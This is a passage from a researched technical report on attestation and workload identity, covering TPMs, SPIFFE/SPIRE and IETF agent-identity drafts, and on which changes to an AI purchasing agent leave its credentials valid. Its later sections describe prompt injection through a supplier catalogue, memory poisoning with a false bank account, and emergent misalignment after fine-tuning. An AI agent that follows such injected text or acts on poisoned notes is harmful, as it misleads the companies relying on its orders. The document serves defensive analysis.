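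If a firmware bug leaks the CDI, an attacker can impersonate the device running that firmware version. Patching the bug gives the device a new CDI. Changes to the built-in routine do not normally alter the CDI, so verifiers have to rely on the manufacturer to control those changes.

### The roles in an attestation

TPMs, DICE chips and TEEs produce evidence in different formats, and a relying party can hardly learn them all. The IETF set out a common vocabulary in 2023, in a document that describes an architecture and is not itself a binding standard. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also numbered RFC 9334, separate these roles:

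| Role | Task | In the bolt example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The rented server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The maker of the TPM |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The operating system's vendor, and the manufacturer for its own harness |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and signs a result | A checking service that the manufacturer runs or hires |
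| Relying party | Acts on the result | The supplier, or a CA |

One organisation may fill several roles. If the manufacturer both supplies the reference values for its harness and runs the verifier, the supplier is in effect trusting the manufacturer to vouch for its own software.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route the evidence. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the supplier, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the answer. The passport model keeps the details from the supplier, which matters because evidence can reveal that a machine runs firmware with a known weakness. It also lets the server reuse a saved result until that result gets too old, even if the verifier is unreachable. The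 background-check model lets the supplier choose the verifier, but the verifier must be reachable at the time of the order.

Both models require a way to tell how old the evidence is. A signed timestamp is the simplest, but it requires a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. A nonce doesn't require the attester to have a clock, but the verifier has to store each nonce it sends. With epoch IDs, a central service regularly sends the same new value to everyone, and attesters include the latest one in their evidence. This suits large fleets because the verifier only has to store a few recent values.

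A recent signature doesn't guarantee recent measurements. If the server last booted in March, a quote that the TPM signed a second ago still reports the March boot. The software might also change right after signing, so the relying party can only decide how much delay to accept.

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published as RFC 9711, defines a standard format for the attestation message. Unlike the architecture, it is on the IETF's standards track. An EAT is a set of claims about a device in one of two existing token formats, JSON Web Token (text) or CBOR Web Token (a compact binary equivalent). It has standard fields for the nonce, the hardware model, the software's name and version, and whether debugging is off. The format leaves policy to each verifier, so two verifiers may reach different verdicts on the same token.

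### Issuing certificates only to approved software

A CA can act as the relying party too. An ordinary certificate request shows, at most, that the applicant holds the private key. If the manufacturer's CA also demands an attestation, the exchange could run like this:

1. The rented server generates a new key pair inside its TPM and asks the CA for a nonce.
2. The TPM signs a quote that covers the boot registers and the nonce. With the same attestation key, it also signs a statement that it holds the new private key.
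3. The server sends the CA its certificate request, the quote, the signed statement, the log and the TPM's certificates.
4. The CA, or a verifier working for it, checks the evidence against the reference values.
5. If everything matches, the CA signs the certificate. Otherwise the server gets nothing.

The supplier needs no attestation software in this arrangement. It checks a normal X.509 certificate, and the CA's policy guarantees that the software was acceptable when the CA issued the certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a public review draft, defines X.509 extensions that carry the evidence or the verifier's result inside the certificate, so a supplier can read the details.

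A program can put evidence in its own certificate without using a CA, and the other party checks that evidence during the TLS handshake. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds on a protocol that does this for programs in a TEE. This approach gives the supplier direct evidence, but every supplier then needs a verifier and reference values for the manufacturer's software.

Attestation supplements the identity check but can't replace it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company network that should admit only the laptops the company owns but admits any healthy laptop from a certain maker. An attacker can buy the same model of server, install the same approved software and pass every measurement check. The CA therefore needs the TPM's keys or the IDevID to tell whose machine is making the request.

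The certificate could also remain valid after the server stops running the approved software, for example if an administrator restarts it with a different kernel an hour after the CA issues the certificate. TPMs offer a partial remedy because they can refuse to use a key unless certain registers hold chosen values. A different kernel changes those values, so the server can no longer use the key or the certificate that depends on it. An approved update also changes the values, so the server has to request a new certificate after each one. A DICE device behaves this way without extra settings if the certificate belongs to its attestation key.

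### What changes after the software has loaded

Neither remedy helps if the attacker changes the running program instead of its files. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel can insert instructions straight into memory. The kernel file on disk is unchanged and the registers still hold the values from startup, so the next quote passes. Thomas and colleagues count this among the main failings of current attestation, especially on servers that go months between restarts. Running the software inside a TEE doesn't solve the problem, because Linux is just as vulnerable to malicious input there as anywhere else.

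One response is to continue measuring after startup. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a long-standing part of the Linux kernel, hashes chosen files when a program opens or runs them and adds the hashes to a TPM register. Keylime collects these records and requests new quotes at regular intervals. According to Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, a single file that is not on the allowed list puts the machine in a failed state.

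*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test in which a server ran an unlisted script. Keylime could detect such a violation in under a second, and the other servers had cut their encrypted connections to the machine after about three seconds. This was a favourable case because the violation was a new file, which is what IMA is designed to detect.

IMA's log also shows only what a file contained when a program opened it, so it can't confirm the file's current state. Ruffin and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sasaki and colleagues, found five vulnerabilities that let an attacker evade detection by IMA and Keylime. IMA is part of the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can undermine it. *PDRIMA* (2025) finds that a series of improved versions of IMA also depend on the kernel.

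Thomas and colleagues, from the University of Kansas, MITRE and the US National Security Agency, tried to close the gap by combining several mechanisms. Their test system is a gateway that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one through four programs in a fixed order. Access rules in the kernel stop all other software from touching the messages or settings, so only a few components can affect the result. The TPM covers the boot, IMA checks the four programs as they launch, and a separate tool repeatedly inspects the running kernel for changes an intruder would need to make to keep control. Attestation slowed the system by only about 1.3%.

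The method does not cover some difficult attacks that exploit two shortcomings in existing kernels and hardware. It also depends on the gateway having one narrow job. A server that installs new tools every week has far more components that could affect the outcome, and its owner would struggle to write such strict rules for it. Control-flow attestation, which records the path a program takes through its code, is designed to catch more run-time attacks.

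Attestation evidence can also be correct but incomplete. Sasaki and colleagues describe an ordinary application that calls a program in a TEE. Attestation covers only the program in the TEE, so it still succeeds when a tampered application sends that program false data. Their design adds a background service that hashes the calling application every time, but it assumes that nobody modifies the Linux kernel after startup. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), which is open for public review, treats the state of a software image and the state of the running system as separate layers of evidence, and includes a chapter on AI workloads.

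### Keeping the reference values up to date

A verifier that checks hashes can't tell a security update from an attack, because both change the hash. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) calls this one of the main obstacles to using attestation in production. The paper explains that giving the verifier the new hashes before each update is hard in practice because packages have complex dependencies, the final settings can depend on the order of installation, and nobody can predict when the next urgent patch will appear.

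Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* warns that the policy its tool generates is very strict, and that a machine will fail attestation after any kernel or system update. The administrator then has to generate a new policy. Doing this from the updated machine is convenient but risky, because the new policy would also approve any changes made by an attacker who got in during the update. Keylime can instead build the policy from a vendor's package repository, which avoids that risk but may take a long time.

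Signatures can replace much of the list. If the vendor signs every file, the verifier needs only the vendor's public key and can accept versions it has never seen. Researchers proposed this for Linux in 2015, but Ozga and colleagues report that the proposal did not win enough support from the communities that maintain Linux distributions, because they would have had to change how they build packages. Their alternative is a server between the package repository and the machines that adds signatures and rewrites installation scripts so that they produce predictable results. It handled 99.76% of the packages in the two main collections of Alpine Linux, a small distribution, and made the repository 3.6% larger.

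A hash on a list identifies one exact version, but a verifier that accepts signatures accepts everything the vendor ever signed, including old versions with known flaws. Secure Boot has the same weakness. Ozga and colleagues reduce the risk by comparing several copies of the repository to find the latest version, which took up to 2.2 seconds with official copies of Alpine's repository on three continents. Someone also has to guard the signing key, and Ozga and colleagues cite past cases in which the keys of major Linux distributions leaked. Property-based attestation reports a property of the software, such as being free of known flaws, instead of its hash.

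Whoever maintains the reference values can make a compromised machine pass, so the values need protection. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes recording each policy in a public log that nobody can edit undetected, along with the link between each TPM's endorsement key and attestation key. If auditors later discover that an attacker compromised the server that registers those keys, they can work out which past attestations are suspect.

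These difficulties help explain why attestation is less common than the hardware for it. *Evolution of Remote Attestation* (Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck), a review of 110 papers from 2020 to 2025, describes its use as still limited in zero-trust networks, which check a device's condition before granting access. Many of those networks rely instead on what the device's own software reports. In *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (2025), Sturmann and Peters, two engineers who gave a talk on Keylime that June, list accessible ways to write policies and handle system updates among the things attestation still needs to be feasible.

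## How does short-lived software get an identity, and why do agent standards start there?

The manufacturer's rented server may run for years, but a cloud system can start twenty copies of the purchasing harness when orders increase and delete them an hour later. Nobody installs a factory key in each copy or checks each one by hand. Engineers call a running piece of software a workload when they give it its own identity. A workload may be a single process or a container, which is a program packaged with the files it needs.

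A common shortcut is to write a password or API key into a program's settings. Every copy of the program then holds the same secret, and so does anyone who has read the settings. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), an open standard, removes the need for a stored secret. The program requests its identity, and software it doesn't control, such as the operating system, reports what the program is.

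### Names and credentials in SPIFFE

A SPIFFE ID has the form spiffe://trust-domain/path, so the purchasing harness might have the ID spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing. A trust domain often covers one company, and a single authority signs every identity in it.

The ID is only a name. To prove that the ID is its own, the harness needs a credential that contains it. This can be an X.509 certificate, in which case the harness proves during the TLS handshake that it holds the matching private key. For systems that expect tokens, it can be a signed token instead. SPIFFE's ordinary token isn't bound to a key, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires.

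### How SPIRE issues a certificate

SPIRE is a widely used program that implements the standard. Its server signs the credentials, and a second program on every machine deals with the workloads there. SPIRE's developers call the second program an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI, so "helper" is a clearer name.

An administrator first writes a registration entry on the server. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, an entry contains the SPIFFE ID to hand out, the properties a process must have to receive it, and a parent ID, which determines the machines where the workload may run. The rest needs no person. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* gives the order of events for a machine in Amazon's cloud:

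1. The helper starts and obtains a document from Amazon that identifies the machine.
2. The helper sends the document to the SPIRE server, which checks it with Amazon. The server may also look up other facts, such as the labels the owner has attached to the machine.
3. The server gives the helper a certificate of its own and the registration entries for that machine.
4. The helper requests a certificate for each entry. The server signs the certificates and the helper stores them.
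5. The purchasing harness starts and asks the helper for an identity over a connection inside the machine. It presents no password.
6. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling and looks up that process's properties.
7. The helper compares the properties with the entries and gives the harness the matching certificate.

Amazon's document is one of several ways to prove that the host is genuine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* also lists a TPM with a device identity certificate, which lets a company base its software identities on its servers' hardware identities. If nothing else is available, the administrator can give the helper a single-use secret called a join token. This is weaker proof, because it shows only that whoever started the helper had the token.

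SPIRE certificates last one hour by default, and the server's signing key lasts 24 hours, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The helper replaces each certificate before it expires and uses a new key pair each time. A thief who copies a key can use it for at most an hour, compared with about six weeks for a 47-day web certificate. An intruder who stays inside the harness keeps access, though, because the helper will give the next certificate to the same process.

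### Which properties SPIRE checks

The properties depend on where the workload runs. This list combines SPIRE's own documentation with that of Cofide, a vendor whose product includes SPIRE:

| Where the workload runs | Properties the helper can check |
|---|---|
| Unix or Linux process | User, group, and optionally the path and SHA-256 hash of the program file |
| Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines | Namespace (a named section of the installation), service account (the name a program runs under), container image, labels, machine |
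| Docker container | Image and labels |
| Linux service run by systemd | Name and resource group of the service |
| Windows process | User's security identifier and program path |

The administrator decides which of these to require, and one can be enough. In an example from SPIFFE, every process in Unix group 1000 on a machine labelled as a web server receives the name spiffe://acme.com/webapp, so two unrelated programs in that group would get the same name.

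The properties mostly describe where a program runs and under what account. A hash of the program file comes closest to the measurements that a TPM records, but *Agent plugin*, the documentation for SPIRE's checks on Unix, shows that administrators have to switch this option on. If the harness is a Python script, the hash covers only the Python interpreter, so it is the same whatever script runs. A rule that requires a particular container image can cover more, since the image normally holds the script as well. No property in the table describes the model that the harness calls.

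SPIRE's documentation calls both the machine check and the process check "attestation". The process check is much weaker evidence than a TPM quote, because the helper accepts the kernel's answer without verifying it. An attacker who controls the kernel can claim any identity registered for that machine, but not identities registered only for other machines, because the server doesn't send those. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, describes the aim as verifying the infrastructure and how the workload was provisioned onto it. A SPIFFE certificate is therefore good evidence for the key claim, but its support for the software claim depends on which properties the administrator chose, and the supplier can't see those in the certificate.

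All processes with the same properties get the same name. Administrators usually want this, since twenty copies of the harness do the same job. A sample configuration from Istio, which manages connections between services, builds each name from the namespace and service account, so every copy under one account shares a name. At an IETF meeting in November 2025, however, one participant argued that a credential should show which instance of a workload is calling, and another replied that instances are still workloads. A company needs to identify the instance if it wants to block one misbehaving copy and leave the other nineteen running.

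The same code can also have several names. In a demonstration, Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) deploys one general summarising program several times, under names such as summarizer-hr and summarizer-tech. SPIRE certificates identify the long-running services that carry the requests, while a separate token names the AI agent and the user. The document server receives a certificate for "agent-service" and a token showing that summarizer-tech is acting for Alice. The agent's name alone grants no access, because a separate list of permissions determines what each agent may read.

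### An AI agent as a workload

Kasselman and colleagues' draft, whose framework is called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), rests on this machinery. They published the last version under their own names in July 2026, and by 9 September the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption makes the text the group's starting point but not a standard, and the WIMSE specifications it relies on were also still drafts that summer.

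A harness is a program that calls other services and needs to prove its name to them. Companies already solve that problem for their other programs, so the argument is that they can solve it for agents in the same way. Kasselman and colleagues therefore class an agent as a workload and require each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier. WIMSE identifiers generalise SPIFFE IDs, so a SPIFFE ID qualifies. Services base their permissions and logs on the identifier, so it must stay the same for as long as the workload's identity exists. Under an ordinary SPIRE setup, twenty copies of the purchasing harness would count as one agent with one name.

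The credential must have an expiry date and should be short-lived. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because anyone who holds a key can use it, the key doesn't identify the caller, and companies tend to keep keys for a long time since replacing them is awkward. Lombardo, a co-author of the draft who works at Amazon's cloud business, writes in *Assembly Required* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake now let customers' programs sign in with workload credentials instead. Older systems that accept only their own kind of credential are still a problem, but an agent may exchange its main credential for one they accept.

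If the supplier has a proxy that ends the agent's TLS connection and opens a new one to the ordering system, the ordering system receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. For such cases, WIMSE defines a token that contains the agent's name and public key. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the signature can cover a hash of the content. Because the signature isn't tied to the connection, someone who captures a signed order could send it again. The supplier therefore has to check the expiry time and the intended recipient, and refuse any request it has already received.

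The draft handles the agent's authority to buy bolts separately from its name, using OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. If a purchasing manager authorises the agent, the supplier's authorisation server issues an access token that lists the agent and the manager in separate fields, and the ordering system must consider both. If someone clicks "approve" in the agent's own window, the agent must still turn that click into an approval from the authorisation server, because a faulty or hijacked harness could report a click that never happened.

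### The model as an outside service

The draft's diagram places the language model outside the agent, next to the tools. The harness signs in to the model's host the same way it signs in to a payment service. The credential therefore identifies the harness, and the manufacturer could switch to another company's model without changing the name. Kasselman and colleagues note that auditors could trace events from end to end if models had stable identifiers too, but they set no rules for issuing them.

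One practical reason for this choice is that the model often runs on another company's machines and serves many customers at once, so it has no fixed tie to one agent. The model also can't keep information secret, so the July version bans giving it the agent's credentials.

The March version had no such rule. Yaron Sheffer, who presents another of the working group's drafts, asked for it in a June review. Bu (2026) quotes that review in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)* and goes further, proposing that the component holding the keys receive only narrow requests from the model and be able to refuse them. A policy would then still apply when hidden instructions mislead the model. The July text contains the ban but no such component. It leaves refusals mainly to the authorisation server and the services the agent calls.

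Sheffer's review also differs from the diagram in calling the model a "component" of the agent, as many people would. If the model is part of the agent, a credential that leaves it out identifies only part of the agent.

### From attestation to posture assessment

Between March and July the draft's treatment of evidence changed as well:

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the framework | A layer of its own, called attestation | Part of issuing credentials, called posture assessment |
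| What it is for | To let agents show what they are, how they started and under what conditions they run | To evaluate signals about the agent, its software, its surroundings and its state |
| Effect on the credential | Determines whether the agent gets one, of what type and with what contents | Can influence those things, and also how long the credential lasts |
| Evidence required | No particular kind | No particular kind, and no particular format or verifier |

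The change is smaller than the new name suggests. In March, Kasselman and colleagues already left the choice of mechanism to each company and accepted a plain statement from the operator as evidence. The July list is longer and includes the agent's configuration. The July text also no longer describes attestation as the agent's equivalent of the identity checks people go through when they open an account. Sheffer's review shows that the merger had already happened by 1 June.

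Two companies can therefore follow the July draft and issue credentials backed by very different evidence. One might require a TPM quote and a signed record of how its developers built the harness. The other might issue a certificate to any process in the right Unix group. Including the evidence in the credential is optional, so the bolt supplier can't assume that anyone measured anything. The draft also ties the assessment to when credentials are issued and renewed, although Sheffer had asked for a mention of fresh evidence attached to individual messages.

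A separate proposal at the WIMSE meeting in July would add attestation evidence to web requests. According to the IETF minutes, one participant objected that the evidence has to be tied to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability of that kind. Another considered it very complex to combine evidence about the platform and the key. Attestation for workloads is evidently hard to standardise even without measuring a model as well.

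### Do agents need something new?

Kasselman argued for reuse to the working group in June. The minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record the argument that "AI is software" and that engineers tend to invent protocols for AI because they wrongly believe everything about it is new. A new protocol also repeats old mistakes, while SPIFFE and OAuth have been used and attacked for years. Lombardo accepts that agents are riskier than other workloads because they choose their tools while running, often work across several companies' systems, and may start and stop within seconds. He thinks these differences call for combining existing parts carefully and building new ones only where a part is missing. One gap the authors found is approval in the middle of a task, because the existing OAuth method assumes that the program knows in advance when to ask. Several of them have since proposed an extension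 in which the service being called requires the approval.

Most people who spoke at the two meetings supported the draft. Some people supported adoption despite serious criticisms. Sheffer, for example, said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear when a company needs OAuth on top of a workload credential. Kasselman is one of the working group's chairs, but another chair, Justin Richer, announced the plan to call for adoption.

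The opponents object to the definition. At the July meeting, one participant wanted to separate "agent" from "workload", and another opposed adopting the draft for the time being because it conflated definitions. A third did not believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program that has only a client ID and a secret, OAuth's version of a username and password, counts as one. The answer matters because SPIRE identifies a program by inspecting the machine it runs on. If the manufacturer rents its purchasing agent from a vendor as an online service, the manufacturer cannot access the process, the kernel or the host. Sheffer raised the same problem in his review. The workload model suits rented agents much less well than programs that a company builds and runs itself.

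*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) addresses platforms that host many agents for each customer. Employees create an agent for a chat channel or a code repository, but usually have no authority to set up credentials at the services it will use. As a result, per-agent credentials are "not issued in practice", all of a customer's agents share one, and the services can't tell which agent did what. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft is exploratory and doesn't represent the company's plans. It proposes that the platform sign a short-lived statement for each agent, using an existing OAuth token format and an identifier that the platform never changes or reassigns. An administrator tells a service once to trust the platform's statements for that customer, and the service then accepts new agents as they appear. The service still has to trust the platform to identify the calling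 agent correctly, and Carleton leaves runtime attestation out of scope.

A similar problem arises when sub-agents use their parent agent's credentials, so that every request seems to come from the parent. Another proposal at the July meeting concerned this problem. Members of the group replied that credentials tied to a private key should be hard to share, and that OAuth already has ways to discourage sharing. Both replies are persuasive when the sub-agents run as separate processes on separate machines. SPIRE has a harder time distinguishing five sub-agents that a harness runs inside one process, because the kernel identifies only one caller and all five match the same registration entry.

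The gap looks widest between companies. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms assume one trust domain and few steps of delegation, and can't properly limit authority that agents pass on to further agents. The supplier in the bolt example has a more basic problem, because it needs the manufacturer's root certificate before it can check a SPIFFE credential. SPIRE can exchange roots with another domain once administrators on both sides have set up the link. WIMSE's architecture doesn't specify how a company would find the keys of a domain it has never dealt with, and in July the group was only beginning to discuss a proposal.

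Even some of the alternatives build on workload identity. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a draft from Huawei, aims to establish "independent identities" for AI agents by applying WIMSE. Some program has to hold an agent's key, and workload identity is the most developed way to give that program a name. The critics' better arguments are about who runs the program and how much of the agent it contains.

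## Which changes in an AI agent leave its certificate valid?

Suppose the manufacturer tests its purchasing agent thoroughly in March, and the supplier agrees to accept the agent's orders up to a set amount. By June the host may have updated the model, somebody may have rewritten the instructions, and the agent's memory will hold three months of orders. If the agent's credentials still verify, the supplier gets no warning that the March tests are out of date.

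The existing standards have their best chance if the manufacturer uses all of them and configures them strictly. In that case, the rented server has a device certificate whose key never leaves the hardware. A TPM records the firmware, bootloader and kernel at each start. SPIRE gives the harness a one-hour SPIFFE certificate only if the harness runs from one approved container image, identified by its hash.

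### The host updates the model

Hosts usually let customers call a model by a pinned name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which refers to one fixed version, or by an alias, such as gpt-4o, which points to whichever version the host currently prefers. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats calling a model only by its alias as a coding fault, because the weights, prompts and safety filters behind it can change without any edit to the customer's program.

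All three credentials keep working when the host moves the model alias. The model runs on another company's machines, so nothing changes on the manufacturer's server, and SPIRE doesn't check the model.

The size of such a change first drew wide attention in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 500 primes and 500 composites and asked whether each number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, mainly because the June version skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt requested and called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised a form of the test that used only primes, and argued that the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not. The balanced set of numbers answers part of that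 criticism, and a supplier would care about changed behaviour in any case. But Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions, so their result shows how much an update can alter, not how often hosts make unannounced ones.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such changes happen. The study monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which hosts serve particular models, for more than four months. Every hour it sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to its possible next words. A lasting shift in these probabilities means that something behind the address has changed. The study found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, slightly less than one per endpoint per year, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download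 and which users might expect to stay the same. Two hosts declined to explain the changes, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. The method doesn't distinguish new weights from new chips or serving software, and at least one of the shifts was probably cosmetic.

In a follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used a test that needs only the model's output, not its probabilities, to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A version number in a model's name therefore doesn't guarantee that the name will keep referring to the same model.

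Some hosts announce such moves. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten releases in nineteen months. When DeepSeek (2026) launched the general release of V4-Pro in August, it advertised major upgrades for agents and added "Model names remain unchanged". In September DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and temporarily sent requests under that name to V4.1-Flash. It planned to do the same with V4-Pro but changed its plan before the deadline, according to Yotta Labs (2026). A manufacturer that reads these notices can retest its agent. They are of little help to the supplier, which probably doesn't know which model the agent uses.

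The model can change from one request to the next. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that Anthropic passes some sensitive requests for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies the user, and the response names the model that produced it. The harness could log that name, but the supplier would see the same certificate on orders from either model.

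The direction in which a new model version shifts an agent's behavior is also hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested essay-grading models across five version changes. Every change made the grading stricter or more lenient by more than chance would explain, and the direction and size of the shift varied even within one provider's models. An agent that judges suppliers' offers could likewise become more or less demanding when its model version changes.

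### The operator swaps or fine-tunes the model

The manufacturer can deliberately change the model by entering another model's name in the harness's settings or by fine-tuning the current one, which means training it further on a small set of examples. It might fine-tune the model on past orders so that the agent learns the company's part numbers.

The device certificate and the boot record stay the same, since neither covers settings or model weights. SPIRE's image rule detects a model change only if developers packaged the model's name or weights inside the approved image. Changing the model then gives the image a new hash, and the harness gets no certificate until an administrator approves the new image. The administrator would normally keep the same SPIFFE ID, so the supplier still sees no difference. If the model's name is in a settings file outside the image, the harness gets its certificate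 as usual.

A small amount of fine-tuning can have wide effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and found that it began to misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they changed the apparent intent by presenting nearly identical code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The 2026 paper reports a broad misalignment rate of 27.7% after fine-tuning, though such rates depend heavily on the questions asked.

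*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes another experiment, closer to the work of a purchasing agent. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one across eight kinds of bad behaviour, and reports that the effect occurs across model families and training methods. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions normally and others badly.

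All of these experiments deliberately used harmful examples. A set of past orders is much closer to the harmless controls, so the manufacturer has no reason to expect rates like these. But it can't rely on tests of the trained task alone, because an agent that still orders the right bolts may now answer a supplier's complaint differently.

### Someone edits the system prompt

The system prompt is ordinary text, and operators often revise it. The three credentials treat it the same way they treat the model's name. SPIRE can detect an edit if the prompt is inside the approved image, but not if the harness loads it from a database or a settings page.

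A two-sentence edit to an agent's instructions can lower its performance even when the underlying model stays the same. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep messages between tool calls under about 25 words and final answers under about 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. A bolt manufacturer with a small test set could easily miss such an effect, since a company that builds both the model and the harness missed it for weeks.

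People without permission can also make edits. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 study lists three incidents that year in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### A new tool appears at run time

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a harness fetch a list of tools from a remote server. Otsuka and colleagues point out that MCP has no authentication for individual tools, so an agent that signs in to a server can use everything the server exposes. If the operator of the catalogue server adds a tool that sends email, the purchasing agent may be able to use it the next time it fetches the list.

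The harness's code, container image and certificate stay the same. The tool server may have its own valid certificate, but that only identifies the server.

Permissions don't fully solve this, because the danger may lie in a combination of tools. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of individually authorised steps can have a result that nobody approved. For example, a purchasing agent normally reads confidential prices and writes to suppliers, but with both tools it can send one supplier's prices to another. Kurtz and Krawiecka give no measurements here, though the example needs little proof.

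### Memory accumulates

The agent's memory is supposed to change, which makes it a poor fit for measurement. IMA, the part of Linux that hashes files after startup, could hash the memory file, but the hash would change after nearly every order, so nobody could publish a reference value in advance. The device certificate and the SPIFFE certificate don't cover the file.

Suppose someone posing as a supplier tells the agent in a message that the supplier's bank account has changed, and the harness stores this as a note. Weeks later the agent pays the wrong account, although its model, prompt and tools are the same ones that passed the tests in March.

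Losing memory can also change how an agent behaves. In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code started deleting the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic reports that the agent became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The harness's code had changed, so a hash of the program would have changed too, but a verifier that accepts any update signed by the vendor would still have accepted the new version.

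### Hostile text redirects the agent

A prompt injection leaves less evidence than the other six changes. A supplier's catalogue might contain a hidden instruction to order 100,000 bolts instead of 10,000. The instruction passes through the model's context, and no file or setting has to change.

Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering, and stress that the agent's credentials remain valid throughout. Current identity systems do not detect that somebody else is directing the agent. Even a credential that covered the model, prompt and tools would still match, because all three are approved.

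### The agent is copied

Copying is the only one of the seven changes that existing standards were partly designed to control. If someone copies the container to another machine, the device key stays in the original hardware. The second machine's TPM may report identical measurements, but it signs them with a different key, so a verifier that keeps an inventory of machines can tell the two apart. SPIRE won't issue a certificate to a machine it hasn't registered.

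These defences have less effect inside the manufacturer's own systems, where all the copies share one SPIFFE ID. A second copy on the same server can also use the same device key if the operating system allows it. The supplier may therefore receive twenty orders from what looks like one agent. If it limits spending per order, twenty copies can together spend twenty times that limit. Otsuka and colleagues describe a related attack on voting and reputation systems, in which hundreds of copies pose as independent participants.

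Someone could also copy the prompt, memory and model name without taking the key. The copy would behave much like the original under a different identity, and nothing would connect the two.

| Change | Device certificate | Boot-time measurement | SPIFFE certificate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host updates the model | Stays valid | Unchanged | Stays valid | The model runs on another company's machines |
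| Operator swaps or fine-tunes the model | Stays valid | Unchanged | Blocked only if the model's name or weights are in the approved image | Model choice is usually a setting |
| Someone edits the system prompt | Stays valid | Unchanged | Blocked only if the prompt is in the approved image | The prompt is data that the harness loads |
| New tool at run time | Stays valid | Unchanged | Stays valid | The tool list comes from a remote server |
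| Memory accumulates | Stays valid | Unchanged | Stays valid | Memory has no approved value to compare with |
| Hostile text redirects the agent | Stays valid | Unchanged | Stays valid | No stored component has to change |
| Agent is copied | Key stays on the original machine | Same values, signed by another TPM | Same name on registered machines, none elsewhere | Keys and registrations belong to machines |

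### Firmware and ordinary software also change

A network switch's firmware also changes, but in a way that is easy to measure. The maker signs each numbered version, and the update takes effect at a known moment, usually a restart, which produces new measurements. One company can supply the reference values because it wrote the code.

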